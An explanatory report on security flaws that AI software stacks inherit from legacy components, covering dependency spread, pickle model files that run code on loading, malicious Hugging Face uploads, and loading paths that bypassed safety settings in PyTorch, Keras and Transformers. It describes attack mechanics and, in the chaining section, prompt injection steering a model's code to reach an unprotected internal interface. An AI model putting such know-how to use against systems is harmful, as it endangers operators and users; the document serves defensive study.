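# Vulnerabilities inherited from legacy components in AI software stacks

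## What AI systems inherit and how inherited flaws compound

An AI system in use is mostly ordinary software. The model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until other programs load it from disk into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), send it requests and return its answers. Developers of AI products write only a small part of those programs and take the rest from earlier projects, including image decoders, file formats, messaging libraries and pieces of the operating system. An *inherited component* is any code, file format or interface that developers take from earlier software instead of designing it for its present use.

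Few teams could put a model online without inheriting most of the software around it, along with flaws that they did not write and may never have heard of. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use. Each public vulnerability normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, made up of a year and a number, and often a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. One of the worst outcomes is *remote code execution*, where an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's machine over a network.

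### Earlier work

Engineers wrote about the burden of inherited software before security researchers counted its flaws. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) applied the idea of technical debt, the long-term burden created by writing software quickly, to machine learning. They suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% *glue code*, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages.

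The 5% figure is a rule of thumb, and Sculley and colleagues were writing about maintenance rather than attacks, but the same mechanism affects security. Glue code ties a system to the peculiarities of one package until trying another becomes impractical, and a team that cannot readily replace a package also keeps its vulnerabilities. Sculley and colleagues also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code that nobody had removed behaved unexpectedly.

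In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for flaws in TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch, three frameworks (libraries in which developers define and run neural networks). Caffe depended on 137 other libraries, TensorFlow on 97 Python modules and Torch on 48 Lua modules. These numbers are not directly comparable because the researchers counted compiled libraries for Caffe and imported modules for the other two. They found dozens of flaws, 15 of which had CVE numbers by publication, and they listed all 15 under packages that the frameworks depended on. Eleven were in OpenCV, a computer-vision library that Caffe and Torch used to read images. A malformed sound file could hang a sample TensorFlow program, and a malformed image allowed remote code execution through a sample Caffe program.

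Newer frameworks have since replaced Torch and Caffe, but there is now more material to study. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, studied 3,049 vulnerabilities. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 312,868 security discussions among developers on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and read a sample of 753 closely. Incompatible dependencies and unsafe *deserialization* were among the most frequent complaints. Deserialization means turning stored or transmitted bytes back into program objects, and AI systems do it every time they load a model.

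### One model file and one request

vLLM, a widely used open-source *inference server*, shows where the inherited parts sit. An inference server is a program that loads a trained model and answers requests to it.

An operator first downloads a model file, often from Hugging Face, and a loader turns its contents into objects that the framework (PyTorch, for vLLM) can compute with. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, each GPU has its own worker process, which loads the model's weights into that GPU's memory. Some model files use pickle, a Python format that can call functions while a program reads the file, so opening one may run someone else's code.

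When a user sends a question with a link to a picture, a process called the API server receives it, splits the text into tokens (the word fragments that a language model works on), then fetches and decodes the picture. Python programs commonly decode pictures using *native code*, which is compiled code, usually written in C or C++, that Python packages call for speed. The API server passes the prepared request to another process, the engine core, through ZeroMQ, a general-purpose messaging library. The engine core selects which requests to run next and sends them to the GPU workers, and the API server streams the answer back to the user. A machine with four GPUs typically runs six of these processes. One published configuration with eight GPUs runs 17, with every API server connected to every engine core.

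All of this usually runs inside a *container*, a package that holds an application and the libraries it needs. Operators often build theirs on a ready-made base image from a company such as NVIDIA. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that one container image may stack several earlier images and draw packages from several ecosystems, so no single list covers everything in it. The Linux kernel and the GPU driver sit below the container.

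| Layer | Its job | What reaches it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Stores weights and settings | Whatever its publisher put in it |
| Loader | Turns the file into program objects | The model file |
| Framework | Runs the model's arithmetic | The loaded objects; traffic from other machines |
| Native libraries | Decode images, sound and video | Media that users send or link to |
| Inference server | Accepts and schedules requests | Prompts, links and request settings |
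| Messaging layer | Moves data between processes | Messages from any machine that can connect to it |
| Container | Packages the layers above | Software in its base images |
| Kernel and GPU driver | Run the work on the hardware | Calls from the programs in the container |

A *trust boundary* is a point where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, which should check it. The link to the picture crosses such a boundary. OSV's *vLLM is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) through `MediaConnector` class* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw at this step. vLLM fetched user-supplied addresses without adequately limiting where they pointed. Since the server sits inside the operator's network, a user could make it send requests to internal services that the user couldn't reach directly.

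The flaw, CVE-2025-6242, has a CVSS score of 7.1, a high rating. The score reflects judgements that an attacker can work over the network without another user's help, but needs some access rights and conditions that are hard to arrange, and that the possible damage to confidentiality and availability is high. In vLLM's *Security* guide, the developers now advise operators to list the domains from which the server may fetch media.

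Other boundaries are easier to overlook because the software's designers assumed that nobody untrusted would be able to connect. The same guide warns that traffic between machines in a vLLM cluster is insecure by default and needs an isolated network. Without that isolation, every internal connection is a trust boundary with no check.

### Four routes of inheritance

Most discussion of inherited flaws concerns *declared dependencies*, the packages a developer names in a configuration file. The package manager installs these along with every package they require in turn, known as *transitive dependencies*. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 52 open-source language models and found 482 distinct packages, 94 of them from Python's standard library. Six in ten packages appeared only once, while a few,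 including PyTorch, appeared in more than three quarters of the models.

A *bundled library* is a compiled library inside another package, where the package manager does not list it. TensorFlow has long bundled libraries for fetching files, storing data and decoding images. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) traced 17 TensorFlow vulnerabilities to the file-transfer library curl, 16 to the database SQLite and four to the image decoder libjpeg-turbo. People who install TensorFlow get these libraries without choosing them. When the curl project fixes a flaw, the fix reaches the bundled copy only after TensorFlow's maintainers rebuild their package and the user installs the new release.

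Developers also copy source code from one project into another. Package lists don't record the copied code, and fixing the original doesn't fix the copy. ShadowMQ, a group of flaws in several inference servers, spread through copied messaging code. Developers also reuse designs, but a similar design is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than a copied file. According to AMD's *ATOM architecture guide*, the company's ATOM inference engine is "inspired by vLLM's architecture" and also uses ZeroMQ between its processes. This similarity doesn't show that ATOM shares any flaw with vLLM, but it can help a reviewer decide where to look.

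The remaining route is *old behaviour kept for compatibility*, where maintainers leave an old code path open so that old files still work. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes an example in Keras, a library for building neural networks. A Keras model can contain small Python functions written by its author, which Keras stored in a form that can run code when the model is loaded. Versions after 2.12 have a "safe mode" meant to prevent this, but Smith and Ingram report that Keras fell back on its old, vulnerable loading code when a model file came from an earlier version. Updating Keras, the usual remedy for a declared dependency, therefore did not close this path, because an attacker could still supply an old-style file to trigger the old behaviour. This is known as a downgrade attack.

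### Spread, persistence and chaining

Inherited flaws *compound*: the risk they pose together grows beyond what a list of separate bugs would suggest. This happens in three ways.

A flaw *spreads* when many products inherit it. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped 13,486 packages related to language models and the 28,704 dependency links between them. Most of the resulting dependency trees have fewer than five packages, but a few large trees hold more than three quarters of all the packages. The five best-connected hub packages have an average of 1,207 direct dependents each. A flaw in one hub, the model-loading library transformers, can affect more than 1,300 packages directly or indirectly. Critical vulnerabilities reached an average of 142 packages at the second step down the dependency tree and peaked at about 238 at the third. These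 figures are upper limits on the harm, because a package can require another without ever calling its flawed function.

*Persistence* means that a flaw stays in use after someone has fixed it. Liu and colleagues found that 75.8% of the model repositories with a dependency file included at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Only 17.3% of all the repositories had ever merged a change to address a vulnerability. Most maintainers seem never to have acted, which was a bigger problem than slow updates. Among those who did update a vulnerable package, half did so within 11 days of the release of a clean version. Some of these repositories presumably accompany finished research and serve no live users, so the 75.8% figure is a better measure of what people download and build on than of services in operation.

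The same study also found that half of the vulnerabilities in these packages had existed for more than 56.2 months before anyone disclosed them, compared with 39 months in a similar study of Python packages in general. Even diligent downstream maintainers could not have patched them before disclosure.

*Chaining* is combining flaws to do more than each allows alone. vLLM has an optional demonstration feature that lets a model write Python code and run it in a container. Unless the operator adds network isolation, that code may be able to contact other machines on the internal network. PyTorch's interface for spreading work across machines accepts connections from anywhere without checks, because its designers meant it only for private networks. An outsider cannot reach that interface directly if the network is properly closed. But a user's text can steer what code a model writes (*prompt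 injection*), and that code, running in the container, may be able to reach the interface. vLLM's developers warn operators about this path. A flaw in vLLM's video handling also did its worst damage only when combined with another flaw.

### The 48-project count

Cesarano and Monperrus tried to measure the total amount of software an AI system inherits. They started with the tasks such a system requires, from collecting data through training to serving and monitoring, and asked a language model to propose open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog or a paper on a working system, confirmed its use in production. They then checked that every task had at least one project and pinned each of the resulting 48 projects to a released version.

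Researchers ran the package manager of each of 48 projects to find out what it would install. The projects declare 4,664 packages, and following those packages' own requirements through every level gives 11,508. The projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they bring in add another 309 million, or nearly four inherited lines for each line that an operator chose directly. About 51 million of the 82.6 million lines belong to shared infrastructure such as container and monitoring software, where a single compromise can affect data collection, training and serving at once.

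The count leaves a lot out. For C and C++ components, Cesarano and Monperrus recorded only direct dependencies. GPU drivers and the Linux kernel are missing because no package manager lists them as requirements. The line count also excludes "vendored" files, which are other people's code kept in a project's own source tree, often as bundled libraries. Copied snippets are counted as the project's own work. In effect, the study measured declared dependencies, the best documented of the four routes, and only part of the other three.

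However, the total is probably too high for any one product. Cesarano and Monperrus chose the 48 projects to cover every job, and few organisations would run all of them. Many of the packages are used only for data preparation or training, which user requests never reach.

### From a count to a probability

It is tempting to turn 11,508 packages into a probability. Suppose that each package has the same small chance *p* of containing a serious flaw, and that a flaw in one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that a given package is clean is then 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one flaw somewhere is

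1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, and *n* = 11,508, then 0.9999^11,508 is about 0.32, so the probability of at least one occurrence is about 68%. For the 4,664 declared packages alone, it would be 37%. An event can therefore be very rare in any single package and still be likely somewhere in the stack.

The 68% is a very poor estimate of risk, though, because *p* is an unmeasured round number chosen for illustration. A value one-tenth as large gives 11%, and one ten times as large gives practically 100%. The result also depends on what counts as a flaw. The dependency files that Liu and colleagues studied had 11.9 entries on average, and 75.8% of the repositories included a vulnerable version. Solving the formula for *p* with those figures gives roughly one in nine, more than a thousand times the illustrative value. This calculation is crude, but the gap is real,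 because known vulnerabilities of every severity are common and flaws that would let an attacker take over a particular system are much rarer.

Flaws are also not independent, because packages share maintainers, copied code and the hubs that Hu and colleagues mapped. If the 11,508 packages came in groups of twenty, and in each group either every package had the flaw or none did, the chance of any flaw would fall from 68% to under 6% with the same *p*. The average number of flawed packages would still be about 1.15. An operator would have trouble less often but would have at least twenty flawed packages each time, which the chance of any flaw does not show.

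Many flaws are also out of an attacker's reach, because exploiting them requires getting data to the faulty code, and many installations have no path to it. Xiao and colleagues made this point about programs that take pictures only from a built-in camera. Malformed images threaten these programs less than those that accept files from the internet, although an attacker might still tamper with the sensor, or imitate the camera and attack the server behind it.

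OSV lists a later flaw in how vLLM's older engine, V0, used ZeroMQ. It affected only operators who split one model across several machines, a setup the maintainers did not expect to be common. V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and the newer engine did not have the flaw. The maintainers decided not to fix it because they judged the repair too invasive for its benefit, and they told users of that setup to keep it on a secure network. Most people who had the faulty code were therefore in no danger from it, but an operator who turned V0 back on and split a model across a second machine would have been exposed without installing anything new.

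## Model files that run code when they are loaded

People routinely download and open model files from strangers, which gives attackers an easy way into their computers. Many of these files are Python pickles, or archives containing one, and can run their author's code when loaded. This is how the format works, and Python's developers stopped claiming it was safe more than twenty years ago.

### How a general Python format came to hold models

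Pickle, part of Python's standard library, converts almost any Python object to bytes and back. Python's *pickle* documentation compares it with JSON, a common text format that by default covers only a few basic types. A program has to convert its own kinds of object before saving them as JSON, whereas pickle usually needs no extra code. The documentation also mentions sending pickles across a network, a use that later caused separate problems in inference servers.

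This convenience suited machine learning, where most people work in Python and want to save a trained network with a single call. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) identifies the decisive step as PyTorch's adoption of pickle as its official model format in 2018. Developers also stored models with NumPy and Joblib, general-purpose Python libraries that were not designed for this, and newer frameworks had to support those files. By tracing calls through the source code, Liu, Meng and colleagues found five libraries whose loading functions can end up calling pickle: NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo. They counted 22 such routes, each with its own way of packing or encoding the data, so a user may load a pickle without realizing it.

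The danger was already public. Splunk's *Paws in the Pickle Jar* (2023) traces early demonstrations of attacks to 2011. A comment in Python's source code, also present in Android's copy, records that version 2.3 (2003) had already brought "the abandonment of any pretense" that loading untrusted pickles might be safe. Python's developers removed the old safety checks because nobody had analyzed them enough to guarantee them, and they knew of no use that would justify the analysis, though public model hubs have since become one.

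### What PyTorch puts in the file

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) compares what each model format can hold. PyTorch's `torch.save` function can store a model's weights, its architecture and the training state needed to resume an interrupted run. Many files contain only the weights, as a dictionary of named *tensors* (arrays of numbers).

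In recent versions of PyTorch, such a file is a zip archive. One entry is a pickle that describes the objects, and other entries hold the numbers as plain bytes. The pickle is usually a tiny part of the file, but it controls how the rest is assembled. For each tensor, it specifies a call to a PyTorch function that rebuilds the tensor from its shape and a reference to its numbers. Loading even a file of plain weights therefore involves calling functions.

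### The pickle machine

Python reads a pickle with a small interpreter called the *pickle machine*. It runs the file's instructions, or *opcodes*, in order until it reaches the STOP opcode. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic.

The machine keeps its data in two places. The *stack* is a pile of objects, and most instructions add something to the top or take something off. The *memo* is a numbered store for objects that later instructions will reuse. If two parts of a model share a list, for example, the machine can build the list once, save it in the memo and fetch it for the second part, so both parts still point to the same list.

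Most instructions create simple values or gather them into lists and dictionaries. Pickle can't have a dedicated instruction for every class that a programmer might invent, so it has general ones for the rest. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, set out what these do:

- **GLOBAL** reads the name of a module and the name of an object from the file, imports the object and puts it on the stack. The object is typically a class or a function. A newer version, STACK_GLOBAL, takes the two names from the stack.
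- **REDUCE** takes a set of arguments and a function off the stack and calls the function with those arguments. The result goes back on the stack.

Other instructions change existing objects, for instance by adding entries to a dictionary. They normally fill in the model, but they can also alter an object that GLOBAL has imported from the running program.

The REDUCE instruction lets a pickle call Python functions. Python has loops, conditions and access to the whole computer, so the pickle machine's simplicity doesn't limit what a file can do. The comment in Python's source lists function calls among the things the machine lacks, but this is true only in the sense that a pickle has no instructions for defining its own functions.

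### Rebuilding a date

A calendar date is a harmless example. Python's `datetime` module has a class called `date`, and pickling the date 20 February 1991 produces the instructions below. (This is the version of the format that was standard in Python 3.0 to 3.7, without the opening version marker and the steps that save items to the memo.)

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
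|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `datetime date` | Imports the `date` class | The class |
| SHORT_BINBYTES | Adds four bytes: 7, 199, 2 and 20 | The class; the four bytes |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the bytes as a set of arguments | The class; the arguments |
| REDUCE | Calls the class with the arguments | The date 20 February 1991 |
| STOP | Returns the top item | Empty |

The first two bytes give the year (7 × 256 + 199 = 1991), and the other two give the month and day. The file holds the class name and these four numbers, and REDUCE creates the date object by calling the class. Without that call, pickle could not restore the date in this form.

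REDUCE works the same way whatever GLOBAL has imported. If the file names a function that runs operating-system commands, the machine imports that function and calls it with the arguments the file supplies.

A pickle stores functions and classes by name, without their code, so it can call only what is already installed on the machine that loads it. Casey and colleagues tried to load and modify 8,058 `torch.save` files and failed with 412, mainly because the libraries the files needed, or particular versions of them, were missing. The restriction offers little protection, though, because Python includes functions that run text as code. Qin and colleagues describe a malicious model that imports one of these, `eval`, and passes it a string of code. Their tool recorded 258 steps in loading that file, only two of which belonged to the attack.

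Whoever creates a pickle file can decide which functions run when it is loaded. A Python class can have a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. Python calls `__reduce__` when it saves an object, and calls the returned function when somebody loads the object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small library that restores its tensors by calling a function that reads weights from disk. An attacker can write a `__reduce__` method that returns a harmful function instead.

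Python's maintainers could not remove REDUCE without breaking the loading of dates, tensors and many old files. They have promised never to change the meaning of an opcode and to keep old pickles readable forever, so the set of opcodes only grows. The first version of the format had two ways to write an integer, the second added three and the third added two more, and a current reader has to accept all seven. Python 2.3 also introduced a registry that lets a pickle refer to commonly used objects by number. More than twenty years later, Qin and colleagues found that a pickle can change this registry while it loads, so that a number refers to a different function from the one originally registered.

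### Why checking the result comes too late

Checking that a loaded file is a dictionary of tensors can't prevent a harmful call, because the call has already run by then. The result is whatever lies on top of the stack at STOP, so the program has no finished object to check until the machine has carried out every instruction. A load that ends in an error can still do harm, because the instructions before the error have already run.

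The check may also pass because, as Splunk points out, an attacker can add code to a pickle and leave the model working normally. The victim gets an object of the right type that gives the right answers, and has no reason to suspect that other code ran.

A useful check has to happen before the file's code runs. Python's documentation suggests signing the data so that a program can detect tampering before loading it, although a valid signature doesn't show that the author is honest. Developers can also restrict what a pickle imports. Python looks up the names in a pickle with a method called `find_class`, which a program can override to reject any name not on an approved list. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting relies on such a list.

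### How many models still use pickle

Four studies of Hugging Face give very different figures.

| Study | Date | Sample | How they identified pickle | Share using pickle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk | March 2023 | Files with common model extensions | File extension | 83.5% of files |
| Casey and colleagues | March 2024 | 22,834 model files in 4,023 of the most downloaded repositories | Byte patterns in each file | About 38% of files |
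| Kellas and colleagues | March 2025 | 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads | File extension | 44.9% of repositories |
| Qin and colleagues | Repositories created July 2025 to June 2026 | 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads | Hugging Face scan results, with further tests where there were none | 9.3% of repositories |

The studies counted files differently, so these numbers don't form a single trend. Splunk's list of extensions included configuration files but left out safetensors, a weights-only format that Hugging Face had released six months earlier, so pickle's share of all model files was probably below 83.5%. Casey and colleagues report that 59% of files used unsafe formats, but they count NumPy, ONNX and others as unsafe. The 38% in the table includes only their `torch.save`, plain pickle and Joblib files, 8,604 in all.

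Both studies looked at popular repositories, but Kellas and colleagues included models of any age, while Qin and colleagues included only those created within the past year. The studies also identified pickles differently, but that probably explains little of the gap between 44.9% and 9.3%, since Qin and colleagues excluded only 580 of their 10,125 suspected files for not needing pickle. The more likely explanation is that most publishers of new models have moved to other formats while people keep using older models.

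In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with pickle models received over 2.1 billion downloads a month, and that the number was still rising. About 1.7 billion of these came from repositories that also offered safetensors, since publishers often keep the old file after converting a model. The figures don't show which version people loaded from these repositories, but more than 400 million downloads a month came from repositories with only pickle models.

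New pickle files still reach many users. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 of them in 929 repositories, including one from OpenAI with 7.2 million monthly downloads.

### Malicious files on Hugging Face

Most pickle files are harmless, and so are many that security tools flag. Scanners usually look for suspicious names in a pickle without running it, so a flagged name is only a reason to look closer. In 2023, Splunk found 39 risky imports in a sample of just over 800 files but did not establish that any of the files was malicious. It estimated that less than 1% of the files were risky. That estimate seems too low unless several of the imports came from the same files, because 39 in 800 is nearly 5%.

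Casey and colleagues gathered stronger evidence in 2024 by loading 12,973 models inside a container and recording what each one did. Their tool flagged 86 files, which they then examined by hand. Seventy-two were false alarms that had briefly opened a connection to the machine they were running on. The other 14 were malicious, about one in every 930 models.

Nine of the 14 opened the same kind of backdoor, which gave someone elsewhere a command line on the victim's machine. The other five look more like experiments. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed a taunt.

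The true number may have been higher, because the tool checked for only a few kinds of behaviour, such as opening connections and starting other programs. It could miss files that only read or wrote data on the disk. Kellas and colleagues later ran it on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for research, and it missed 40. However, Casey and colleagues checked 383 randomly chosen models by hand and found nothing their tool had missed.

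In the same study, Casey and colleagues added a harmless test command to model files and got it to run in 96% of 10,528 cases. This figure shows what the formats allow, not how many published files are malicious. The successful cases also include 1,901 ONNX files, where the command ran only because the researchers' own script extracted it from the file's metadata and executed it.

In the newest data, from Qin and colleagues, Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 2,998 pickle files "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers read through the instructions in the 21 "unsafe" files and found them all harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in pictures, and used `getattr`, an ordinary Python function that an attack could also use. The researchers also inspected 685 pickle files for which Hugging Face had no scan result and found none malicious.

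In total, the researchers inspected 706 files and found none that were malicious, but they did not manually check the thousands of files labelled "safe" or "caution". Popular repositories are also unlikely to contain malware, because a malicious upload would have to attract over 1,000 downloads a month without anyone removing it. Even research collections contain mistakes. Qin and colleagues ran one model from Kellas and colleagues' malicious set in a sandbox (an isolated environment), found that it did nothing malicious, and dropped it from the set.

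None of these studies gives a rate for all of Hugging Face, which had more than 1.8 million models by July 2025. Confirmed attacks seem rare among widely used models, but loading a malicious model can have serious consequences. Kellas and colleagues cite pickle models that stole login credentials or gave attackers remote access, and say almost all known malicious models on the site use pickle.

### Whether weights need pickle

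There are good reasons to use pickle. In the comparison by Casey and colleagues, safetensors can store weights but not a model's architecture or training state, while `torch.save` can store all three. A researcher who stops a long training run halfway wants to save everything at once. Because pickle saves an object's data but not the code of its class, developers can fix a bug in the class and still load objects they saved earlier. Existing programs also rely on pickle to open years' worth of *checkpoints*, the saved states of models.

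Storing only weights takes very little of this flexibility. Kellas and colleagues examined 252 harmless models made with 16 libraries. Models from 12 of the libraries imported only three to five different names and called just two functions. A plain dictionary of weights would require about the same: one call to create the dictionary, another to rebuild each tensor, and a name for the type of number stored. All 157 models from these 12 libraries loaded with PyTorch's default approved list.

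None of the 95 models from the other four libraries did. Those libraries were flair (for text), PyAnnote (for audio) and two generations of YOLO. The model files contain custom Python objects as well as weights, and the newer YOLO models together imported 63 different names.

The 252 models were not a random sample, so the proportion that loaded can't be generalized to Hugging Face as a whole. Kellas and colleagues also checked 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model needed something outside PyTorch's short list of approved functions. The models in the other 85% or so needed only functions on that list, although the pickle format can call any function on the computer.

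Some of the remaining demand for pickle files comes from habit. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released these large language models as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found that some people who adapted them added a pickle file to record their training arguments. These arguments are mostly numbers and short text, which JSON could hold.

Old checkpoints are a stronger reason to keep pickle, and they constrain library maintainers as well as users. One of the PyAnnote models refers by name to a class that the library no longer uses, so PyAnnote's maintainers have kept a stub of that class in their code and marked it in a comment as being for backward compatibility.

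## Safety settings that some loading paths ignore

When maintainers can't remove a dangerous loading feature without breaking old files, they often add a setting that turns it off. PyTorch, Keras and Transformers (Hugging Face's library for downloading and running models) all have one. Researchers have found loading paths in all three where the setting didn't apply, although users reasonably expect it to cover every model the library loads.

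These gaps are easy to create because one loading function often handles several file formats. It chooses a reader by inspecting the file, or just the file's name, so whoever made the file decides which reader runs. If only some readers apply the user's safety setting, an attacker can supply a file that goes to a reader that ignores it.

| Library | Protection | What it failed to cover | First fixed version |
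|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | `weights_only` | TorchScript archives, which contain programs | 2.6.0 |
| Keras | `safe_mode` | Model files in the older `.h5` format | 3.11.3 |
| Transformers | `trust_remote_code` | GPU code named in a model's configuration file | 5.3.0 |
| NeMo | PyTorch's list of approved functions | Function names in a model's settings | 2.3.2 |

### PyTorch's approved list

PyTorch's main loading function, `torch.load`, has a `weights_only` option that limits what a pickle can do. The PyTorch code change that introduced it, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, allowed only simple values such as numbers and text, lists and dictionaries of them, and a few of PyTorch's own types, including tensors.

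With the option on, PyTorch reads the file with its own pickle machine, adapted from Python's. This reader stops with an error if a GLOBAL instruction names anything outside the approved list. The comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* show that the list includes the functions that rebuild tensors, so ordinary weights still load. Users can add other names they consider safe.

The option was off by default until version 2.6, although an operator could force it on for a whole program with an environment variable (a value that a program reads from the operating system when it runs).

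CVE-2025-32434, a PyTorch flaw disclosed in April 2025, allowed remote code execution even with `weights_only` on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives it a CVSS score of 9.3 and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected. The original report, in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, notes that PyTorch's security documentation had described loading with this option as safe.

Published accounts differ on the cause of the flaw. In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, Zhou and Song (2025), two Alibaba Cloud engineers, attribute it to TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model as a program that can run without Python. They discovered that `torch.load` still accepted TorchScript files even when `weights_only` was on, then found weaknesses in TorchScript that let them run their own commands. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting torch package* (2025) attributes the flaw to an old format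 that stored models in tar archives. A commenter in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025) gives the same explanation and adds that PyTorch had no safe way to load those archives.

Zhou and Song's account is the stronger evidence because they found and reported the flaw. The other explanation may come from the code change that the Red Hat commenter identified as the fix, since that change blocks tar files. The disagreement matters little to anyone who has upgraded, because PyTorch's source code for version 2.6 blocks both formats when `weights_only` is on.

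A single call to `torch.load` has to handle several file formats. It first checks whether the file is a zip archive. If it is, PyTorch checks whether the archive contains TorchScript or ordinary saved objects, and sends TorchScript files to a separate loader that doesn't use the approved list. If the file isn't a zip archive, PyTorch tries to open it as a tar archive and, if that fails, tries an older layout with no archive.

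That separate loader offered more than 2,000 built-in operations, including some that could read and write files, according to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), a third-party summary of a talk by the same researchers. According to the summary, the researchers also demonstrated attacks on vLLM and Transformers, both of which load models through PyTorch.

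An approved list also can't protect against mistakes in the reader that enforces it. GCVE's *GHSA-63CW-57P8-FM3P* (2026) describes CVE-2026-24747, a flaw in the restricted reader. A malicious file could apply an instruction meant for dictionaries to another kind of object, or declare a different amount of data than it held. Either could corrupt the program's memory and might let an attacker run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) gives 2.10.0 as the first safe version, so upgrading to 2.6 fixed the earlier flaw but not this one.

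TorchScript may still be a risk. Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports on research from the Black Hat Asia 2026 conference in which a TorchScript file triggered a memory error despite the `weights_only` setting. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a live installation of OpenSearch, a search engine. The newsletter doesn't name a PyTorch version, so the attack may have depended on a version earlier than 2.6.

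PyTorch's developers have since described the option more cautiously. In October 2025 they added its limitations to their security policy and to the documentation for `torch.load`, according to the change history of *Serialization semantics*.

### Keras's safe mode and the older file format

A Keras model can contain functions written by its author, in *Lambda layers* between the network's other layers. Smith and Ingram explain that Keras saves their code with `marshal`, a standard Python module. A malicious function can run before anyone gives the model any data.

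Safe mode blocks Lambda layers and is on by default, but it was designed only for the newer `.keras` format. Keras 3 also reads `.h5` files, a legacy format it supports for backward compatibility, according to *CVE-2025-9905* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. `load_model` sent files with names ending in `.h5` or `.hdf5` to an older reader without passing on the `safe_mode` setting. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 as affected and gives a CVSS score of 8.7.

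Keras 3 could still write `.h5` files, so attackers could exploit CVE-2025-9905 with a new model file made in the current version of the library. The downgrade attack that Smith and Ingram described required a file from an old version.

Whether this was a bug is debatable. Keras's documentation said that safe mode applied only to the newer format, and the person who reported the flaw accepted that the behaviour was partly intentional. They objected that Keras would run the function without a warning even when a user had explicitly asked for safe mode. The reporter asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. This was a very small, informal test, but Keras users with less security training seem unlikely to do better.

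Safe mode did apply to the newer `.keras` format, but Keras let an untrusted file turn it off. A `.keras` file is an archive that includes a configuration file with instructions for rebuilding the model. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) describes how an attacker could write a configuration that called Keras's own function for disabling safe mode. A Lambda layer in the same archive could then run its code.

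### A configuration field in Transformers

Some models on Hugging Face need Python code that Transformers doesn't include, so their publishers put it in the models' repositories. Transformers runs this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The setting is off by default, and some organisations forbid their staff to turn it on.

Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains CVE-2026-4372, a flaw that let a model run its publisher's code even with the setting off. The attack began with `config.json`, a text file that comes with each model and lists properties such as vocabulary size. Transformers copied every field in this file onto an object, including any that the library's developers had meant only for internal use.

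One internal field, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code that calculates attention, which a language model uses to relate the words in a text to each other. Developers write specialised versions of this code, called *kernels*, that run faster on GPUs. In March 2025, Transformers added support for downloading kernels from Hugging Face. If the internal field named a repository, Transformers would download the Python package stored there and run its code by importing it, without checking `trust_remote_code`.

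The developers had anticipated part of the problem. Transformers removed the internal field when saving a configuration and overwrote the public version of that field when reading one. But it didn't remove the internal field when reading a configuration, which was necessary to prevent the problem.

In PyTorch and Keras, the unprotected readers handled separate file formats, one of them kept for old models. Transformers had copied every field since the library's early days, but this became dangerous only when developers added a new feature. Pluto Security traces the vulnerable path to a cleanup of the kernel code that shipped in version 4.56.0 in August 2025. Dropping support for old files would not have prevented the Transformers flaw.

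OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) reproduces the official record, which lists all versions before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security's narrower range, 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, is more convincing because it is based on the specific change that created the path. An operator who follows the official record might upgrade an older version that didn't have this flaw, a fairly harmless mistake.

The attack also required `kernels`, an optional package that handles the downloads, so users of vulnerable versions who had not installed it were safe from this flaw. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions during the roughly six months before the fix, but only about 1.7 million of `kernels`.

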